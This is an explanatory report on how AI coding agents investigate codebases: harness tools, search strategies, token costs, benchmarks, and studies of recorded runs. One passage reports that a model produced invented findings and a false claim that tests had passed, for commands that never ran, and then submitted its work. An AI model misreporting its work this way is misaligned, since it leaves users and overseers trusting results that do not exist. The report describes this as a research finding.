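# How AI coding agents investigate a codebase before they change it

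## How a coding agent works: the model, its tools and the transcript

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, read files and edit code over many steps. People give it work they would otherwise give a programmer, such as resolving an issue, which is a written report of a fault in a program or a request for a change. The agent works in the program's repository, the folder that holds its source files, tests and documentation along with a history of every change. It produces a patch, a set of lines to remove from the repository and lines to put in their place. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, and running it is a quick but imperfect way to judge the patch.

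Some fixes change only one line, and nearly all the work is finding that line. A language model works on tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write combined in one call. A large codebase contains many times more tokens than that, so the agent has to choose what to read before it knows what the files contain.

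### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's task. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as `cat README.md`. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

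The tools are mostly simple. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness from scratch with tools to read, create and edit files, list a folder's contents, find files by name, search file contents for a pattern, fetch a web page and run any shell command (the kind people type into a terminal). They also ran a version with little more than the shell, which is enough in principle because shell commands can also search, read and edit files.

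The growing record of instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs is the transcript, and one attempt at one task from start to finish is a run. Each new step is a sample from a probability distribution:

p(next output | instructions, task, all earlier calls and outputs)

The vertical bar means "given", and everything to the right of it is text in the transcript. The model generates its output one token at a time, conditioning each token on the transcript and the output tokens before it. Each token is sampled, so two runs on the same task can diverge at any step. They tend to diverge further because different tool calls return different outputs.

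The model keeps nothing between steps. Codex sends the complete transcript with every request, so only the transcript and the current files on disk carry over from step 7 to step 8. The model's earlier reasoning carries over only because the harness sends it back, which Codex does in encrypted form. A harness can also shorten the transcript (compaction) or give part of the job to a subagent, a second model instance with its own transcript. In either case, the model works from the text it receives.

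The transcript can therefore differ from what is on disk. If the agent reads a file at step 5 and edits it at step 20, the transcript still contains the old version. To guard against mistakes of this sort, Fan and colleagues' harness blocks edits to any file the agent has not read in the current session. It also compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to detect changes from outside.

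Tool outputs are also the agent's only source of information about the repository. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents find the code they need, describes a run without them. The model Devstral 2, given an issue in the web framework Django, produced a single response of nearly 14,000 tokens that contained 107 commands, invented findings and a claim that the tests had passed. None of the commands had run, because the harness accepts exactly one command at a time and rejected the response. The model's next step was to submit its work.

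### One bug, from issue to patch

Requests is a Python library for sending web requests. Each request carries headers, which are named lines of information for the server, and a `Session` object holds default headers for many requests. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, a user can leave a session's header out of one request by setting it to `None` (Python's value for "nothing here") in that request. In the issue psf_requests-1921, which *CONTEXTBENCH* describes in an appendix, a user instead set a header to `None` on the session itself, and the library sent the server the literal word "None".

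The following example is a plausible investigation based on the library's code, not the log of an actual run. The issue mentions sessions, so the agent searches for `class Session` and gets back a path, `requests/sessions.py`. This step can require judgement. *SWE-agent* (2024) includes a run on a different Requests issue in which a search for `sessions.py` turned up two copies. The model wrote that the copy under `build/lib` was likely a build artifact, a leftover from packaging, and opened the other one. Fixing the leftover copy would not have changed the real library.

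Next the agent reads the file, which has 553 lines in version 2.2.1 of Requests. Its `prepare_request` function gets each request ready for sending and produces the headers by calling `merge_setting` on the request's headers and the session's, so the agent reads `merge_setting` too. This function copies the session's settings into a new dictionary (a table of keys and values), then adds the request's settings, replacing any session settings with the same keys. It ends with a clean-up loop that goes through `request_setting`, the settings of the single request, and wherever it finds the value `None`, deletes that key from `merged_setting`, the combined dictionary.

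The bug is that the loop checks only the request's settings, so it never deletes a `None` that came from the session.

Before editing, a careful agent would check the type of `merged_setting`. For headers it is a `CaseInsensitiveDict` rather than an ordinary dictionary, imported at the top of the file from `structures.py`. In the current version of Requests, this class looks up each key by its lowercase form, so `Accept` and `aCCEPT` count as the same header, and its constructor passes any data it receives to an `update` method. These details matter for any edit that deletes keys or builds a new dictionary.

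Then the agent reproduces the fault, to make sure that it has understood it. A short script will do, and it needs no network:

```
s = requests.Session()
s.headers["Accept-Encoding"] = None
p = s.prepare_request(requests.Request("GET", "http://example.org"))
print("Accept-Encoding" in p.headers)
```

With the faulty code, this prints `True` because the header is still there. The project's own test makes the same check and appears in Supermodel's code documentation page *test_headers_on_session_with_None_are_not_sent()*.

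If the loop went through `merged_setting` instead of `request_setting`, it would delete entries from the dictionary it is looping over, which can stop a Python program with an error. The current Requests code avoids this by first collecting the keys whose value is `None` and then deleting them, as a comment in the code explains. The original fix instead added one line after the merge to rebuild the dictionary without its `None` entries. It came out in version 2.3.0 in May 2014, according to Requests' *Community Updates*. After making either of these edits, the agent runs the script again to check that the result is now `False`, and runs the test suite in case other code relied on the old behaviour.

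In a real run on this issue, Prometheus, one of the five agents that *CONTEXTBENCH* compares, retrieved the methods with which `CaseInsensitiveDict` gets and sets a single item but never looked at its constructor or its `update` method. Its patch built a new `CaseInsensitiveDict` from a generator, a Python expression that yields items one by one, and 26 tests failed, with symptoms including dropped headers and broken authentication. *CONTEXTBENCH* concludes in its appendix that the constructor needs a mapping (a dictionary-like object) and that the agent would have known this if it had read the constructor.

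That diagnosis is doubtful. The line of `merge_setting` that creates the merged dictionary already passes the constructor a list of key–value pairs, not a mapping, and the `copy` method also passes it pairs in the current version of the class. So there is good evidence of what the agent failed to read and which tests failed, but weaker evidence that the failure to read caused the test failures.

### What reading costs

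Since the harness sends the whole transcript at every step, the model processes the same file again and again. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds 3,000 tokens. The first request holds 3,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the last 120,000. In total the model has processed

3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 3,000 × 820 = 2,460,000 tokens,

or about twenty times the length of the final transcript. Doubling the run to 80 steps brings the total to 9.72 million, nearly four times as much, and this is the quadratic growth that Bolin acknowledges in Codex. Early reading is the most expensive kind. A 3,000-token file that enters the transcript at step 1 goes through the model 40 times, while the same file at step 40 goes through once.

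When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, prompt caching lets the provider reuse its computation for those tokens and charge less for them. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the saving at up to 90% of the cost of input tokens. If every repeated token in the 40-step run were charged at a tenth of the full price, the run would cost as much as about 354,000 full-price tokens instead of 2.46 million. Bolin reports that an early bug made Codex list some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to cause cache misses.

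Cached tokens cost less than uncached ones but take up just as much room in the context window. At 3,000 tokens a step, the 32,000-token window that was the smallest Fan and colleagues tested would overflow at the eleventh step.

### Scoring what an agent finds

The usual measure of a coding agent is its resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the final patch passes the tests. This tells a researcher little about the search that came first. An agent may read all the right code and then botch the edit, or stumble on a passing patch after reading very little. So the makers of some benchmarks mark in advance the code that a solver needs, the gold context, and compare it with what the agent retrieved. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent found. Precision is the share of what the agent retrieved that belongs to the gold context. F1 is their harmonic mean:

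F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the gold context is 50 lines long, and an agent reads 200 lines, 40 of which are gold. Its recall is 40/50 = 0.8, its precision is 40/200 = 0.2, and its F1 is 0.32. A second agent reads only 20 lines, all of them gold. Its recall is 0.4, its precision is 1, and its F1 is about 0.57. The second agent gets the better F1 even though it missed 30 of the 50 lines it needed. F1 treats a surplus line and a missing line as equally bad, which is questionable for bug fixing because a surplus line only adds a few tokens, while a missing line may make the patch fail.

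The score also depends on the unit counted. *CONTEXTBENCH* scores whole files, definitions (such as functions or classes) and single lines separately. If the gold context for the Requests bug were only `merge_setting`, which is 29 lines long, an agent that read all of `sessions.py` and nothing else would have a precision of 1 by file and about 0.05 by line.

### The benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). It consists of 500 issues from 12 Python repositories on GitHub, all checked by people, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark of the same type, and *CONTEXTBENCH* drew on a pool of 1,865 tasks from it. Both benchmarks test agents on fixing issues in a repository, whereas Terminal-Bench tests them on completing whole jobs in a terminal.

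OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about the strongest models. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests rejected working patches in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other problem was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions.

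For anyone studying how agents investigate, contamination is the worse of the two problems. The Requests fix has been public since 2014, so a model that remembers it can go straight to `merge_setting`, and in the transcript this will look like a short, skillful search. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. Comparisons between two agents on the same tasks should be more reliable than absolute scores, because a test that rejects correct patches rejects them for both agents.

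Coding agents have meanwhile taken on longer jobs. As of December 2026, the strongest ones often complete work that would take a skilled programmer a full day or more.

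## How agents are built to search a repository: evidence from their source code

A model can request only the searches that its harness offers. The harness's source code shows which search tools exist, how much text each one returns, and whether the model, the user or a fixed program picks the next step in an investigation.

### A study of thirteen open agents

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the harnesses of 13 open-source coding agents. Rombaut started with 22 candidates and kept those that were made for coding, had readable source code and were not near-copies of one another. Some of the 13, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, are products that programmers use in a terminal. Others, such as SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, began as university projects for resolving benchmark issues. Two well-known commercial agents, Claude Code and Cursor, are missing because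 their makers do not publish readable source code, so this report has to rely on their documentation instead.

For each agent, Rombaut picked one fixed version of the code, traced the main loop and filled in the same template, which included an entry on how the agent finds relevant code. Every claim had to include a file and line number. Language models helped with the reading, and Rombaut checked their observations against the code. Rombaut later rechecked 296 claims, confirming 267, correcting 19 (mostly line numbers that had shifted) and leaving 10 as minor simplifications. The classifications are therefore one person's judgement, but anyone can check them against the cited lines.

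Rombaut did not run the agents, so the study can't show whether a model calls a tool that is in the code, calls it at the right moment or makes good use of the results. Rombaut deliberately left out performance, arguing that published scores come from agents running different models and that the model affects a score more than the harness does. The details also go out of date quickly, because several of the agents were changing during the study.

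### Two ways to divide the work

Eight of the 13 agents give the model general search commands and let it decide where to look. Their harnesses do not analyse the code. The other five (Aider, Agentless, AutoCodeRover, Moatless Tools and Prometheus) analyse the repository themselves and build an index, ranking, graph or similar structure for the model to use. Rombaut counts seven search strategies in all, and some agents use more than one.

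| Strategy | Agents | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, DARS-Agent | Runs text searches that the model writes |
| Syntax-aware search | AutoCodeRover, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent, Prometheus | Looks up classes and functions in parsed code |
| Repository map | Aider | Ranks files by the references between them |
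| Graph search | Prometheus | Stores the code as a graph and answers queries about it |
| Embedding search | Moatless Tools | Finds code whose meaning is close to the query |
| Step-by-step narrowing | Agentless | Asks the model for files, then functions, then lines |
| Test-based ranking | AutoCodeRover | Ranks methods by which tests run them |

The division between the eight agents in the keyword group and the other five is not entirely sharp. DARS-Agent has syntax-aware search as well as shell commands, and Moatless Tools offers plain text search alongside its indexes. But the groups also differ in who controls the run. In all eight keyword agents, the model chooses every next step. In the other group, a program fixes the order of the phases in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, and the user picks the files in Aider.

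*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, similarly distinguishes fixed workflows from agents that plan their own steps. According to the survey, a fixed workflow is easier to control and spends less on exploration, but it depends heavily on how well its designers chose the steps. An autonomous agent needs less design but has more trouble with cost, growing transcripts and recovery from errors. The survey adds that many of the strongest systems combine the two.

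### Shell search

Programmers were searching code from the command line long before language models, and an agent with a shell can use the same programs. `find` lists files by name. `grep` prints the lines that match a pattern, and `ripgrep` (typed as `rg`) is a faster program of the same kind. For the Requests bug, two commands would get the model to the faulty function:

```
grep -rn "merge_setting" requests/
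sed -n '30,70p' requests/sessions.py
```

The first prints every line in the folder that contains `merge_setting`, with its path and line number, so the definition and the calls to it appear in one list. The second prints only lines 30 to 70 of a 553-line file, so the agent carries less text into every later step.

Shell search needs no preparation, works on text in any programming language and always reads the current files on disk. But it only matches characters. In a large project, a search for `update` returns comments, variable names and unrelated methods along with the relevant one. A search for `login` finds nothing if the programmers called it a session. The model therefore has to search for the same word the programmers used, and then filter the results.

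Some harnesses offer no search tool besides the shell. mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal agent from the SWE-agent team, has a single tool that runs shell commands, which the model uses for all its searching, reading and editing. OpenHands has at least nine tools, but the model still searches through the shell.

Codex is similar. Rombaut counted more than 20 tools in it, including some that let the model look up more tools during a run, but classed its code search as plain keyword search with programs such as `grep` and `ripgrep`. A note in *Agent IDE*, a third-party copy of the Codex repository, describes a change that makes the harness sort shell commands into listing, searching and reading (`rg --files` lists, `git grep` searches) so that its summaries of them are more accurate. The change doesn't give the model a new way to search.

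### Dedicated search and view tools

A harness can also wrap these operations in separate tools with fixed parameters, which lets its designers control how much text one call adds to the transcript. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes three such tools in Claude Code. Glob finds files by name and returns up to 100 matches, sorted by modification time, with a flag if there are more. Grep, which runs on `ripgrep`, searches file contents. By default it returns only the paths of matching files, but the model can request the matching lines or a count instead. Read returns a file with line numbers. If the file exceeds a token limit, Read returns the first part with a notice of how much is missing, and the model can request the rest by line range.

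Small design choices in these tools affect what an agent finds. Grep skips files that git is set to ignore, which typically include build output and downloaded packages, while Glob lists them. An agent that looks for `sessions.py` by name could find an outdated copy in a build folder that a content search would skip. A more serious problem was that, before version 2.1.208, Claude Code answered a malformed search pattern with "No files found", even when the text was in the repository. A model that relied on this message would have concluded that the code did not exist. Current versions return the error, so the model can correct the pattern.

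Claude Code can also use a language server, a program that lets a code editor jump from a function call to the function's definition. The model can use it to find all references to a name or trace which functions call which. But the tool stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the relevant programming language, so by default Claude Code searches by text.

Anthropic has since moved partly away from dedicated search tools. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), the native macOS and Linux versions of Claude Code replaced Glob and Grep with `bfs` and `ugrep`, two search programs that the model runs through the shell. Anthropic gave speed as the reason. A later release let users restore the separate tools with a start-up option. To keep long shell output from filling the transcript, Claude Code saves the output to a file when a successful command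 prints more than about 30,000 characters, and gives the model a short preview and the file's path.

Claude Code has also loosened its rule that a model must read a file in the conversation before editing it. The rule still applies to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models, but newer models can usually edit a file they have not opened. The model must still quote the text it is replacing exactly, and that text must occur only once in the file unless the edit is set to replace every occurrence. This makes it hard for the model to edit lines it has never seen, but doesn't require it to read the surrounding code.

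The model decides what to search for and when to stop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases (gathering context, acting and verifying) that blend into one another. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last. The harness also adds a few prompts of its own. For example, it notifies the model when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk, which partly addresses the problem of outdated file contents in the transcript.

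### Searching parsed code

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which records where each class and function begins and ends and what it contains. Given a request for the method `clean` in the class `ModelChoiceField`, a harness can use this tree to return exactly that method, whereas a text search returns matching lines.

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes seven search tools built on this principle, which work only on Python code. A search for a class returns its signature, an outline with the headers of its methods. A search for a method returns its full code, and a search for a fragment of code returns it with three lines on either side. The outline is important because it spares the model from reading the whole class, which can run to hundreds of lines in a large project, when it usually needs only one or two methods.

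In each round of the search, the model lists all the lookups it considers necessary, the harness runs them, and the model decides whether the results are enough to understand the issue. Once it decides they are, it lists the places to change, and a second model instance writes the patch from the collected code.

In one example, the model worked on a Django issue, a request to include the invalid value in the error message of a form field called `ModelChoiceField`. In the first round the model looked up that class, a related class called `ModelMultipleChoiceField` and a method named `clean`, which seemed a likely place for validation. `ModelChoiceField` had no `clean` method, but its outline listed `validate` and `to_python`, which the issue had not mentioned. The model fetched both in the next round and saw that `to_python` raised the error without the value. `ModelMultipleChoiceField` already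 included the value in its message, which gave the model a pattern to copy. The resulting patch passed the tests.

The version of AutoCodeRover that Rombaut read has eight search and reading tools, allows up to 15 rounds and shows at most three full results per query. The instance that writes the patch has no search tools, so it cannot fetch another function if it finds that it needs one. An agent with a fixed set of tools can also fail by calling tools it doesn't have. Zhang and Fan compared their agent with SWE-agent on 300 tasks and found 23 that only SWE-agent resolved. The main reason was that their agent's model kept calling search tools that did not exist, such as one to search for a file, and sometimes failed to make a valid call even after an error message.

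Name-based search, in parsed code or plain text, needs a name to start from. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, found that 35.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 41.2% of those in SWE-bench Pro do not mention the faulty files or functions. In their system, icat-agent, a model first checks whether the issue names the faulty file, names the faulty function, describes the expected fix and gives enough information to reproduce the fault. If any of these is missing, an agent with syntax-tree tools explores the repository first and hands over a short structured summary rather than its transcript. For an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, the summary gave the file, the class, the method, a suspicious loop at lines 795 to 806 and the other parts of the class that the loop affects.

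### Ranking code by test results

Names in an issue can also mislead an agent. One Django issue illustrated its bug with two made-up classes, `Product` and `Order`. AutoCodeRover searched Django for classes with those names and ended up looking through a file of test models.

Test results are a source of hints that does not depend on the wording of the issue. If a function runs in the tests that fail and rarely in the tests that pass, it is a good suspect. This method, spectrum-based fault localization, is older than language models, and AutoCodeRover is the only one of the 13 agents that uses it. The harness records which methods each test runs and gives every method a score by the Ochiai formula:

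score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the method, n_f is the number of failing tests that do not, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it. *FDG* (2021), a paper on how much individual tests help to diagnose a fault, explains that a piece of code is more suspicious the more closely running it correlates with failure.

Suppose two tests fail. Both run function A, and so do two passing tests. For A, e_f = 2, n_f = 0 and e_p = 2, which gives a score of 2/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71. Both failing tests also run function B, but so do eight passing tests. B's score is only 2/√(2 × 10) ≈ 0.45, so the agent should look at A first.

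The Ochiai score is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of failing tests that run the function, e_f/(e_f + n_f), and the share of tests running the function that fail, e_f/(e_f + e_p). For A these are 1 and 0.5, which gives 0.71. A function run by only one of the two failing tests and no passing tests has fractions of 0.5 and 1, so it gets the same score. Passing tests that never run a function don't affect its Ochiai score, but *CharmFL* (2021), a fault localization tool for Python, counts them too because it also offers several other formulas.

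This scheme gives low scores to code that many passing tests also run. For example, `merge_setting` in Requests runs almost every time the library prepares a request. If one failing test and 99 passing tests run it, it scores 1/√(1 × 100) = 0.1, although it contains the bug. A bug-free function that only the failing test runs scores 1.

AutoCodeRover therefore uses the ranking only as advice. The harness gives the model the issue and the five highest-scoring methods, which it describes as the output of an analysis tool. The model can look up any that seem related to the problem. The ranking also requires at least one failing test. Zhang and Fan used the developers' own tests for each task in their experiment, in which the ranking raised the number of resolved tasks from 57 to 66 out of 300. A new issue often has no such test yet. The version in Rombaut's study has an optional first stage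 in which the model writes a test that reproduces the fault.

### Aider's repository map

Aider gives the model no tools to call, so the model never opens files on its own. The user chooses which files it may read. The harness adds a map of the repository to the prompt to give the model some idea of the rest of the project. A full map would not fit, so the harness selects the most important parts.

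Rombaut describes how it does this. Aider parses every file and notes which names each file defines and which it uses. This yields a graph in which an arrow runs from each file to the files whose definitions it refers to. Aider then ranks the files with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In its basic form the rank of a file f is

R(f) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(g)/L(g)

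where N is the number of files, the sum runs over every file g that refers to f, L(g) is the number of files that g refers to, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each file passes most of its rank on to the files it depends on, so a file ranks high if many files refer to it, or if a few important ones do.

If files A and B both refer to C, and C refers to A, the ranks are about 0.49 for C, 0.46 for A and 0.05 for B. Only one file refers to A, but it is the top-ranked file, so A's rank is almost as high as C's. No file refers to B, so it gets the minimum rank.

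Aider tailors the map to the current task by multiplying the weight of any name mentioned in the conversation by 10, and that of files the user has added by 50. It then adds entries in rank order and uses a binary search to find the longest map that fits the token budget. Aider has to parse the whole repository at the start, but it caches the results. The ranking favours code that much of the project depends on, so the map may omit buggy code in a file that little else depends on, unless the conversation mentions a name from that file.

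### Searching a graph of the code

Aider uses its graph once, to make a list, while other systems let the model move through a graph step by step. One of them, Prometheus, parses code in 20 languages and stores it in a graph database, with nodes for files, syntax tree elements and pieces of text. The model has ten tools for querying this database and one for reading files.

LocAgent and CoSIL, two research systems from 2025, use graphs that record how parts of the program depend on one another, such as which files import which and which functions call which. A search starts at a function that the issue points to. The model looks at its neighbours in the graph, picks the most promising, reads them and continues from there. In Requests, for instance, one step along the calls leads from `prepare_request` to `merge_setting`, so the model doesn't have to guess a search term. But the options multiply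 with each step. If every function has five neighbours, up to 25 functions are two steps away and 125 are three steps away, so the model has to discard most branches without reading them.

Such a graph can also miss connections. A syntax tree shows that a line calls something named `update`, but in a language like Python it often doesn't show which class's `update` will run, because that depends on the object the program is using at that moment.

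Even with a complete graph, the model has to query it for the right code. In its failed run on the Requests bug, Prometheus never looked up the constructor of `CaseInsensitiveDict`, although its tools could easily have found it.

### Embedding indexes

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar numbers. A harness can compute an embedding for each piece of code in advance, compute another for the model's query, and return the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. Of the 13 open agents, only Moatless Tools gives the model a search tool of this kind.

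Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, relies on embeddings much more. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes how the editor splits code into functions, classes and other logical blocks, turns each block into an embedding and stores the results in a database on Cursor's servers. A query such as "where do we handle authentication?" can then find a file called `middleware/session.ts`, even if the word "authentication" appears nowhere in it. Text search would miss that file unless the model searched for "session".

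Semantic search needs an index that keeps up with the code. Cursor updates its index every five minutes, processing only the files that changed, and semantic search becomes available once indexing is 80% complete. An agent can make many edits in five minutes, so a semantic search may return results based on code the agent has already rewritten, while `grep` searches the current files.

Cursor's agent uses both text search and an embedding index. When the user names a specific function or error message, the agent searches for the exact text with Cursor's own search engine. When the user describes a behaviour, the agent starts with the embedding index, then searches for the exact names it finds. Cursor reports that the agent answers questions about a codebase more accurately with both methods than with text search alone.

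Anthropic apparently came to a different conclusion. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, a post on Vadim's personal blog, reports that the engineer who built Claude Code said early versions used an embedding database. The team reportedly dropped it because letting the model search step by step was simpler and worked better. This account is second-hand, and the two companies may have measured different things. For example, answering a question about unfamiliar code is a different task from fixing a bug whose report contains an error message to search for.

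### Agentless's fixed sequence

Agentless is a series of ten scripts rather than an agent loop, and each script reads the previous one's output from a file. The model answers one question per call, and no transcript carries over between calls. It first identifies the files likely to need a change, then the classes and functions within those files, and finally the lines. Each call includes only the code that the previous call selected. Other scripts then prompt the model for candidate patches, 20 by default, and choose one by majority vote.

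This keeps every prompt small. If a prompt still exceeds 128,000 tokens, Agentless drops files from the bottom of the ranked list and shortens functions to their headers. The cost of a run is easy to predict because the model cannot add steps of its own.

Agentless also cannot go back to an earlier step, so if the first call leaves out the right file, no later call can find it. If each of the three steps kept the right location 90% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), before the model had written any code. Agentless can reduce this risk by drawing several sets of locations and writing patches for each, and the original experiments used four sets. But all the sets come from the same narrowing procedure. An agent that searches in a loop can instead read a function, notice a call to code in a file it had not considered, and open that file next.

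## What recorded runs show about searching, reading and first edits

Transcripts of finished runs show which searches a model requested, out of those the harness's source code allows. Researchers usually sort every step into a category, such as searching, reading, editing or testing, and then compare successful runs with failed ones. They find only correlations, because they don't interfere with the runs.

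### Early studies of failed runs

For *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled the steps of 120 agent runs, 40 each from AutoCodeRover, OpenHands and RepairAgent, which fixes bugs in Java programs. About a quarter of the runs had succeeded. In the first fifth of a run, half of OpenHands's actions were exploring and searching. By the last fifth, three quarters were writing fixes, reproducing the bug and running tests. Half of RepairAgent's actions in the first fifth were already fixes and tests.

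Agents repeated actions more often in failed runs than in successful ones. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of actions repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 7.3% and 0%. Agents in failed runs also ignored what they found more often, for example by repeating a search instead of following up on the results.

RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 rounds and its failed runs averaged 40. The agent is designed to keep trying until it finds a fix or reaches its 40-round limit, so a run that never finds a fix will last about 40 rounds whatever the agent does.

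In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied many more runs. These came from OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks. For all three agents on both benchmarks, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) and 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified). Failed runs also varied more in length. For OpenHands on Verified, the standard deviation was 81 steps for failed runs and 40 for successful ones, because some failures ended quickly while others went on for hundreds of steps.

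In one of the failures, Prometheus was working on a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint was ignoring its users' lists of files to skip. Prometheus correctly worked out that Pylint applied the lists too late, but it then kept searching for how Pylint handles configuration options until it hit a limit, and it never wrote a patch.

Most failed runs edited the right files. On Lite, 72–81% of failed patches changed every file that the developers' fix changed, and on Verified 59–67% did. The share of failed runs that read the right files was probably higher, since an agent can read a file without editing it.

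These are early results. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, and Prometheus used GPT-4o for its Lite runs. The agents also used different models, so the differences between them can't be attributed to their harnesses.

### Length and difficulty

Failed runs may be longer than successful ones only because hard tasks take more steps and agents fail them more often. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, and solves nine of ten easy tasks and three of ten hard ones. Its successful runs will average 37.5 steps and its failed runs about 56, even though the two are equally long within each kind of task.

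In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so they could compare runs both by agent and by task. Within each agent's runs, they found the familiar pattern that failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps against 44.0 for the successful ones.

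The second comparison is also hard to interpret, because the agents that solve a given task tend to be the stronger ones, and stronger agents may work longer on everything. Separating the effects of run length and agent strength would take many runs of the same agent on the same task, and this data set has only one run per agent per task. Still, the reversal undermines Majgaonkar and colleagues' suggestion that a harness could save money by stopping long runs early, because such a rule would mostly stop work on hard tasks.

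### When the first edit comes

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents that made their first edit later had higher resolve rates, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of tasks, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved more than 78%. Each of the six agents they examined more closely started editing at about the same step whether the correct patch was short or long.

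This correlation comes from only 19 agents, and the newer models among them both read more before editing and write better code. It is therefore weak evidence that a given model would do better if it delayed its first edit.

nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (April 2026), a post on a software company's blog, compares two model families in the same harness. It covers 730 runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro, recorded in October 2025, with a script sorting the steps by command and file name. On average, Sonnet began editing 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 began at 50%. The post sums this up as Claude editing early and working things out as it goes, while GPT reads first and then tries to fix the problem in one go.

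The percentages exaggerate the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5 because they depend on how long a run continues after editing. Sonnet's runs averaged 77.5 steps and GPT-5's 59.5, so the first edit came at roughly step 27 for Sonnet and step 30 for GPT-5. Reading, searching and reproducing the bug took up 49% of Sonnet's steps and 61% of GPT-5's, or about 38 and 36 steps per run.

Sonnet and GPT-5 investigated for about the same length of time, though GPT-5 opened more whole files (about seven per run, against Sonnet's four). They differed more in testing. Sonnet ran a broad test suite about eight times per run and GPT-5 less than once, and about 40% of GPT-5's runs included no checking. The harness may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. About a fifth of its tool calls failed, most notably because it kept calling `apply_patch`, an editing tool that exists in Codex but not in SWE-agent.

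For newer models, nilenso used sessions that the programmer Mario Zechner had published from work on real GitHub issues. The first edit came 47% of the way through with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, at about step 15, and 63% of the way through with GPT-5.4, at about step 26, so GPT-5.4 waited longer by both measures. But Zechner's opening prompt told the model to read all related files in full, propose a fix and change nothing until asked, so the timing of the first edit depended partly on when he gave permission.

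The first edit in a recorded run can be hard to locate. Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, examined two public collections of runs and found that neither recorded the state of the files at every step. A reader can tell that a file changed between two viewings but can't always tell which command changed it. An agent can also edit with a short script instead of the editing tool. In the runs that nilenso studied, GPT-5 did this 245 times and Sonnet five times, so a reader who looks only for editing-tool calls could place some of GPT-5's first edits too late.

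### CrossSWE: tasks that span several repositories

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent comparison of model families, collected 171 tasks that each require changes to at least two repositories. In one task, logins failed because a program called oauth2-proxy merged several cookies (small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser) into a single header. The fix required changing oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list, and changing Higress, a program that passes on web traffic, to handle each cookie separately.

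To make sure that every task needed changes in all its repositories, the team split the developers' fix by repository and tested every combination of the parts. The team kept a task only if the target tests passed with the whole fix and failed with every other combination, including no fix at all. The resulting tasks are large, with 56% of the reference fixes changing more than ten files, compared with 6% in SWE-bench Pro.

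All five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, where the shell is the only tool, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per run.

| Model | Resolve rate | Average steps | Average input tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 32.9 | 0.97 million | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 152.7 | 17.54 million | $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29.2 | 1.31 million | $0.52 |
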